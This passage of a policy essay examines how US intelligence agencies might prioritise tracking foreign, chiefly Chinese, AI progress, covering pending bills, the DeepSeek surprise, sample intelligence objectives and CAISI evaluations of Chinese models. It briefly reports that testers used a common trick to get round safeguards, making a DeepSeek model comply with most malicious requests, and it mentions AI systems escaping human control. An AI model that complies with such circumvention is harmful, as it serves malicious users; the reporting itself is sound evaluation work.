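| Senate bill, May 2026 (not law by mid-October) | Whether a foreign country can be trusted with American AI | An assessment before each export approval or agreement | The DNI | None stated | Officials who approve exports and agreements |
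| House bill, July 2026 (not law by mid-October) | Mainly the agencies' own use of AI | Funding and management rules | The intelligence agencies | A significant increase; no published sum | None, since it mainly concerns tools |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 (active in November) | Risks and opportunities of AI, and the federal role | A report within 120 days | Clayton | None stated | Trump and Wiles |

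The SCSP rank and the Action Plan's sentence come closest to a standing priority on foreign AI progress, but neither includes a question that a collector could try to answer. An official could write one quickly. For the invented Shanghai company, the official might ask whether its next model is likely to match the best American one at writing software within a year, and request an answer by March, when the government must decide on a new export rule. The official would also have to say which other work could wait.

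### Who should measure the gap

A government must also decide who should judge how close its rivals are in AI. If it runs a national AI project, the project's leaders have a reason to make rivals look close, since they can then ask for more money and fewer restrictions. A separate body responsible for tracking rivals would not have that motive.

Suppose analysts estimate that a foreign laboratory is six to eighteen months behind. The head of the national project could tell the president that it may be "as little as six months" behind, while an official who wants stricter safety rules could say "as much as eighteen". Both statements would be accurate. A separate body that reported the whole range, with the evidence for each end, would make it harder for either official to mislead the president.

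Separation would not remove every motive, because a body that exists to track foreign AI also gets a larger budget if foreign AI looks alarming. It would need people who understand how frontier models work, and many of them have jobs or investments in the companies that build such models. To measure the gap between foreign and American models, it would also need to know what unreleased American models can do, and companies might be reluctant to tell it.

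The United States leaves frontier development mostly to private companies, so it has no single national project that a tracking body would need to be separate from. The Super Intelligence Force still raises a similar problem. Trump has made Clayton responsible for helping the country stay ahead, and as DNI he also oversees the analysts who would report that it was falling behind or that its lead was safe. This could bias their reports even if Clayton is honest, because analysts may notice which conclusion would help him in his other job.

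An international agreement to limit the training of very powerful AI models would create another need for intelligence, because each government would want to know whether the others were complying. Inspectors could check declared sites, but national intelligence agencies would have to help look for hidden ones. The agencies would report on compliance, a narrower subject than AI progress in general, to the officials who decide whether to stay in the agreement.

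The Senate's proposed assessment would help a president decide whether to sign an agreement, but it would not cover whether the other side complied afterwards. Tracking compliance would require a continuing duty to report, with enough staff to carry it out even in years when nobody suspected cheating.

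## How the AI proposals compare with the record

A search found no published study that tests the AI proposals against earlier priority lists, so the comparison here is new. The closest source is a set of reactions to the Action Plan from staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Oliver Guest, an IAPS researcher, called the plan's clause on foreign frontier projects "critical" because the Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to have surprised many policymakers with the model it released in January 2025. He argued that American leaders could plan better responses if they had more warning. That is a good reason to want intelligence on foreign AI, but Guest did not discuss whether making the subject a priority would produce the warning.

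### Before DeepSeek's release

*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, is the most detailed criticism of the agencies. DeepSeek claimed its R1 model beat a leading OpenAI model on several tests and had cost far less to develop. Within days its app was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said the release had surprised them.

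Yet Chinese media had been publishing glowing profiles of DeepSeek since its founding in 2023, with details down to the size of its new office. SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, had written about DeepSeek's capabilities several times. The company is based in Hangzhou, which ran China's largest scheme for subsidising computing power, worth up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year. According to the essay, analysts who followed Chinese AI policy would have known to watch companies from that city.

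The author concedes that all of this is easier to see afterwards. If 200 Chinese AI companies attracted flattering profiles and subsidies in those years, an analyst who reported on all of them would have included the right one without helping anyone. She would have had to narrow the list to perhaps ten, and the technical work that SemiAnalysis was following would have been more useful for that than the floor space.

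The only evidence the essay gives in the agencies' defence is reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot by autumn 2024. So somebody in government knew what the company could do, but the reports don't show that anyone warned the president. The author infers from the policymakers' surprise that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research. That inference is weak, because most of the agencies' work is secret and officials also miss warnings that analysts have written. No outsider can check the files on DeepSeek, whereas Jeremiah had access to the files after India's tests.

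If the criticism is right, the DeepSeek case most resembles India's in 1998, when too few analysts were working on the problem. Lack of access was not the main obstacle, at least to learning that DeepSeek mattered. China had been at or near the top of the American list for decades, so a high rank for the country was evidently not enough. A more specific priority might have helped if it had led a manager to give someone who read Chinese and understood machine learning time to follow a dozen developers.

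The essay's remedies, including new collection priorities and regular comparisons of American and foreign technology, match those in SCSP's *Memo to the President for Intelligence* (2025), in places almost word for word. The two therefore count as one opinion. The essay uses DeepSeek as a new argument for proposals that already existed.

### One objective in three versions

The 1955 rules for Cold War objectives are still a fair test of a draft objective. An objective had to serve national security policy, cover a critical problem that needed special effort, stay valid over time, and guide resources without becoming a requirement. The three drafts below are hypothetical examples.

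- Too broad: foreign developments in artificial intelligence.
- Too narrow: the release date of DeepSeek's next model and its score on a named software test.
- Usable: the ability of foreign developers, above all in China, to build AI systems that match or surpass the best American ones in military, cyber or scientific work, and when they are likely to do so.

| Rule | Too broad | Too narrow | Usable |
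|---|---|---|---|
| Serves security policy | Only in part, since it covers shopping apps as well as weapons | Only if a decision depends on that one model | Yes; it bears on export controls, defence planning and the time available for safety work |
| Critical, and needs special effort | No; most of the subject is public | Doubtful; the developer will announce both facts | Yes, provided that routine research covers what is public |
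| Lasts | Yes | No; it expires on release | For several years, because it names no company or test |
| Guides resources without being a requirement | No; it would justify almost any request | No; it is already a requirement | Mostly; it favours a leading Chinese developer over a minor one elsewhere |

The narrow version has a further weakness, which is that a list of names cannot include organisations that do not yet exist. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), an American study, used open sources to describe some 30 Chinese organisations and built a prototype "watchboard" for tracking them. DeepSeek did not exist that year, so no list drawn up then could have included it. The study did warn that it might have overlooked an advance in "a provincial lab or hiding in plain sight".

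The usable version is also imperfect, because what "the best American ones" refers to changes every few months and analysts could reasonably disagree about what counts as a match. Montague found the balance between breadth and detail the hardest rule to apply, and it would be no easier to apply to AI.

Suppose the DNI adopts this version and the government must decide in March whether to tighten a rule on chip exports. An analyst wants to know whether the invented company in Shanghai will have trained a much larger model by then. Following Montague, she sets aside what she will learn from ordinary work. The company's papers describe some of its methods, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, can test its current model. She still needs to know how many advanced chips are working together in its new data centre and when training began.

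By Bundy's standard, a request for only the number of chips would be useless to most collectors. She asks instead about things that people and cameras can see, such as the size of the power supply, the cooling units on the roof and the date the night shift started.

A satellite photograph and a former electrician's account indicate a power supply of 45 to 75 megawatts. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its cooling, the site can run between 30,000 chips (45,000 ÷ 1.5) and 50,000 (75,000 ÷ 1.5). She estimates from the company's last model that the new one needs nine million chip-days (one chip-day is one chip running for one day). Training would take 180 days with 50,000 chips (9,000,000 ÷ 50,000) and 300 days with 30,000 (9,000,000 ÷ 30,000). If it began on 1 October, as one source claims, it should end between late March and late July.

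Her finished report is half a page long. She judges that the company will probably finish training between late March and late July, so a rule adopted in March would come too late to stop this model but could slow the next. She has moderate confidence in the range of chips and low confidence in the starting date. She writes that nobody can yet tell how good the model will be, because that depends partly on methods the company has not published.

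Whether the objective led to this report depends on why the satellite photographed the city. If it would have done so anyway, the analyst could have written the same report without a list. If the objective is the reason the satellite pass went to her instead of a colleague who wanted pictures of a shipyard, the list changed what the agencies collected.

### How AI differs from Soviet missiles

Anyone can download, run and test the open-weight models that many Chinese developers release, which was not possible with Soviet missiles. CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on rented cloud chips, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). For released models, a government may therefore need testers more than spies. The secrets are mostly in earlier stages, such as unreleased models, chip supplies and plans.

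Unlike Soviet missile designers, private companies also advertise. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. But CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months, using nine sets of tests, some of which DeepSeek could not have seen.

CAISI estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. On the published scale, 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the two models that DeepSeek's figures placed level with it, scored 999. So on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 1,260, about 93 per cent. An analyst who relied on DeepSeek's claims would have missed most of this gap.

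The terms in the AI proposals are less settled than "missile" was. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but Hannas and his co-authors rejected the term as ambiguous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models drafted and researchers checked, describes a survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. An agency that had to report when China would reach AGI could give answers 69 years apart from the same evidence, depending on which definition it used.

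Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that Trump's order of September 2026 requires officials to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence". A definition would help with paperwork, but collectors would still need to know which abilities matter. Sarma and colleagues suggest observable triggers for rethinking policy, such as an AI system that completes software projects that take several weeks on its own. An intelligence objective could name abilities like these instead of using the term AGI.

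Another difference is that comparing American and foreign AI requires information about American companies. The Pentagon knew how good its own missiles were, but the best American AI models belong to private developers, which may keep them unreleased for months. US law restricts what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans, and a high rank on a priority list does not lift that restriction. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still a bill, includes a section on how agencies may pass on nonpublic information about "United States persons", a legal category that includes American companies.

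Intelligence specialists must get through an onerous review even for friendly contact with people in American industry, because the agencies treat it as intelligence collection, according to an essay in The Cipher Brief that calls for looser rules. CAISI can do some of this work more easily, since it is the government's main point of contact for companies that want their models tested. But Oscar Delaney of IAPS noted that the Action Plan offered much more on watching foreign developers than on transparency from American ones, whose internal models were ahead. The government could end up knowing more about a downloadable Chinese model than about the unreleased American model it wants to compare it with.

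### Five things a priority would need

As far as anyone can tell, the earlier lists worked best when a particular manager was responsible for the task and had people who could use the answers. They failed when nobody had to give anything up or check what had changed. A list for AI must also keep up with the field. The table applies these tests to the main proposals.

| Proposal | Named owner | Work to drop | People to judge answers | Review of results | Revision |
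|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's review of priorities | Council staff and ODNI | None named | None provided | None | Once |
| SCSP's higher rank | President and DNI | Older subjects in general; none named | Outside experts on contract | Yearly net assessments could serve | Yearly assessments |
| Action Plan's clause | Five bodies, no lead | None named | CAISI and the Energy Department | None | None set |
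| Senate's export assessment | DNI | None named | Not stated in public summaries | Not stated in public summaries | At each export decision |
| Super Intelligence Force | Clayton, but with no reported task on foreign progress | None named | Some among its leaders | None for intelligence | One report in 120 days |

Congress can address a foreign technology more explicitly than it has addressed foreign AI. In the act for fiscal 2026 (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025), one section calls for a National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese advances in biotechnology, and another concerns a mission manager for China. The act's title on AI has no equivalent for foreign developers. The committee has also proposed to make "countering hostile foreign cyber actors" a national intelligence priority by law, and it could have written a similar section on foreign frontier AI.

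No proposal names a subject that should lose people or money. Jenny Marron of IAPS pointed out that the government was cutting budgets and staff when the Action Plan appeared, so agencies would have to make trade-offs to carry it out. Leaving those choices to individual managers may lead to the kind of unplanned neglect that the House staff described in 1996.

A shortage of qualified people would be harder to fix than the lack of an owner. In 1966 the CIA had warehouses of tape that nobody had exploited, and an AI priority could similarly lead agencies to accumulate technical documents that few analysts understand. Cara Labrador of IAPS wanted a reserve of AI specialists who already held security clearances, because in a crisis the government could not wait months to hire and clear them. CAISI has some qualified people, but its survival was in doubt until about six weeks before the Action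 Plan, and no law then guaranteed its existence.

Clayton's force includes two officials who could help. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office, among the force's leaders. Kupor's office could make specialists easier to hire, although that isn't among the force's reported tasks.

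Results are easier to review in AI because a forecast about a foreign model can often be checked within months, when the developer releases the model. Some of Colby's questions might have stayed open for decades. CAISI could compare the forecasts with its own test results, and it would have less reason than the forecasters to judge them generously.

Suppose an agency makes 20 forecasts in a year, each with a range that it thinks has an 80 per cent chance of containing the true result. About 16 of the ranges should contain it. If only ten do, the analysts are overconfident, and if all 20 do, the ranges may be too wide to be useful. None of the proposals includes such a check, and it would not cover models that developers keep secret, which may matter most.

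AI changes quickly enough that an annual list looks slow. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that surprised Silicon Valley. It ranked third in the world on one index that month but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments will be too slow if the most important advances come in the late 2020s. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

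A priority list need not change every 72 hours, though. A well-worded objective could last for years while analysts changed their questions each month, and the DNI can already change a priority's rank at any time. Canada's CSIS could plausibly say that an out-of-date list had made little difference to its work, but that would be hard to believe if the list were of AI models.

### What the agencies have published since

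The public Annual Threat Assessment is the easiest place to look for a response to the orders. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) already covered Chinese AI in March 2025, four months before the Action Plan. As Dille reported for the trade news site MeriTalk, the agencies judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They also noted how quickly Chinese developers were producing new models.

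A year later the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave AI its own heading in the assessment, beside quantum computing. The agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor, as quoted in Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Their top concerns for the American homeland included drug trafficking, migration and terrorism, but still not AI. The assessment also deals mainly with the coming year, so any work on where foreign developers will be in 2029 would probably not appear in it.

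These changes are weak evidence about a priority list's effect. Congress requires the assessment every year. Gabbard (2026), then DNI, testified to senators that it followed an existing "structure of priorities", apparently the one in Trump's National Security Strategy. A new heading may therefore reflect the president's published strategy, and the same analysts may be doing the same work under it.

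CAISI's evaluations have a clearer link to an order. NIST states in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the first evaluation responded to the Action Plan, which had directed CAISI to study Chinese models and publish its findings. The evaluation came out about ten weeks after the plan.

| Chinese model | Release | CAISI's findings published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
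| DeepSeek R1 and two later models | January 2025 (R1) | 30 September 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | The most capable Chinese model when released, but behind leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 (preview) | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Far behind on offensive cyber tasks |

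The first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The second evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, was complete five weeks after the model's release.

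CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, carried out the fourth assessment together, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and measured how far it got toward exploiting them. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and the leading American models 76 per cent. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, however, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

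CAISI's model testing is the best public example of an instruction on foreign AI followed by regular output. It also fits what the CIA's inspectors found in 1966 about direct orders. But CAISI is not an intelligence agency, and it tests models that anyone can obtain. The instruction it followed was also separate from the clause on collecting intelligence, and nobody outside government can see what that clause has led to.

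The evaluations also cannot show what the order added. DeepSeek's release had alarmed Washington six months before the plan, and an American testing centre might well have examined its models without the order. Each new Chinese model also gave CAISI a reason to publish, whatever its instructions. On 8 September 2026, The Korea Times reports, the FBI, the NSA and the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. Biden's review of priorities, the Action Plan or just the companies' conduct could have contributed to that statement.

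A proper test would compare foreign AI with a similar technology that had not risen on the priority list. Biotechnology is an imperfect comparison because Congress singled it out for an intelligence estimate at the end of 2025, which gave agencies a separate reason to work on it. Quantum computing shares AI's section of the threat assessment. The ranks of all three technologies are secret, as are the dates of any changes and the work that the agencies stopped.

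### Authority, recruitment and continuity

The best argument for a standing priority on foreign AI is that it would give someone the authority to insist on collection. Biden's 2022 order already requires a validated priority for signals intelligence, and a manager who wanted to intercept a foreign developer's communications would have a weak case without one. This matters because many of the targets are private companies. But existing priorities on China or military technology may already cover most of the important targets, and nobody outside government knows whether the lack of an AI priority has ever prevented an intercept.

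A standing priority also helps recruitment, but more slowly. An agency needs years to build a staff who read Chinese and understand how to train a large model, and a manager is more likely to start if she expects the subject to remain a priority after the news coverage fades. But China's high rank had not produced enough specialists by 1966. A standing priority can support a request for posts, but it can't create the specialists or match the salaries that AI companies pay.

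Ranking AI as a priority might also keep analysts on the subject between surprises. Attention to Chinese AI rose sharply with DeepSeek in January 2025 and again with Kimi K3, and officials who follow the subject only at such times will always be late. However, the CIA's environmental programme depended more on its patrons than on its rank. AI has already had two White House "czars" in Trump's second term, David Sacks and Clayton.

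Some policymakers doubt that they should wait for intelligence. Michael Kuiken sits on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has called for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Soon after DeepSeek's release, he told Axios that the United States should assume China's progress could surprise it at any time, and that the country "shouldn't rely on the intelligence community" to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought.

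The record supports part of Kuiken's argument. India's tests and Iraq's missing weapons show that a government should have plans that do not depend on the agencies being right. But Kuiken was arguing for a race, and a government that always assumes a rival may be about to win will never see a reason to slow down. Intelligence can also show that a rival is further behind than feared, which is useful if moving fast carries its own risks.

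Suppose a government wants its companies to spend six months on safety tests before they release a powerful system. If they led by eight months, they would still be two months ahead after the tests, but if they led by two months, they would be four months behind. CAISI and DeepSeek gave almost exactly these two figures for the same model, and a president who believed the wrong one could skip tests that the country had time for or lose a lead he thought was safe.

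Both figures come from organisations with an interest in the result. DeepSeek wanted customers, and CAISI is part of a department whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented CAISI's first evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". NIST states that CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, which is a safeguard, though CAISI still decided which tests to include. Other estimates measure slightly different things. According to The Decoder, the British institute put open models four to seven months behind. Huxiu reports that the Center for a New American Security put China three to 12 months behind.

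American companies may also gain from a frightening estimate of China's progress. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* cites a Bloomberg columnist who thought China's advances could be a "gift" to American companies because they strengthen the case against regulation. Ranking AI as a high priority could add to the pressure inside the agencies, as constant demand for reports may have done before the Iraq war. An analyst working on a top AI priority may reason that failing to predict another advance like DeepSeek's could end her career, while nobody will punish her for overestimating China's progress.

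A priority concerned only with who is ahead would also leave out the danger of developers losing control of their AI systems. Guest and his colleague Joe O'Brien, in the IAPS reactions, criticised the Action Plan for concentrating on the race and playing down the possibility of powerful AI systems that no human controls. They thought the United States and China might need to agree on shared guardrails. A Chinese laboratory a year behind the frontier could still lose control of a dangerous system, so an objective on foreign AI would have to cover how well developers control their models as well as how capable those models are.
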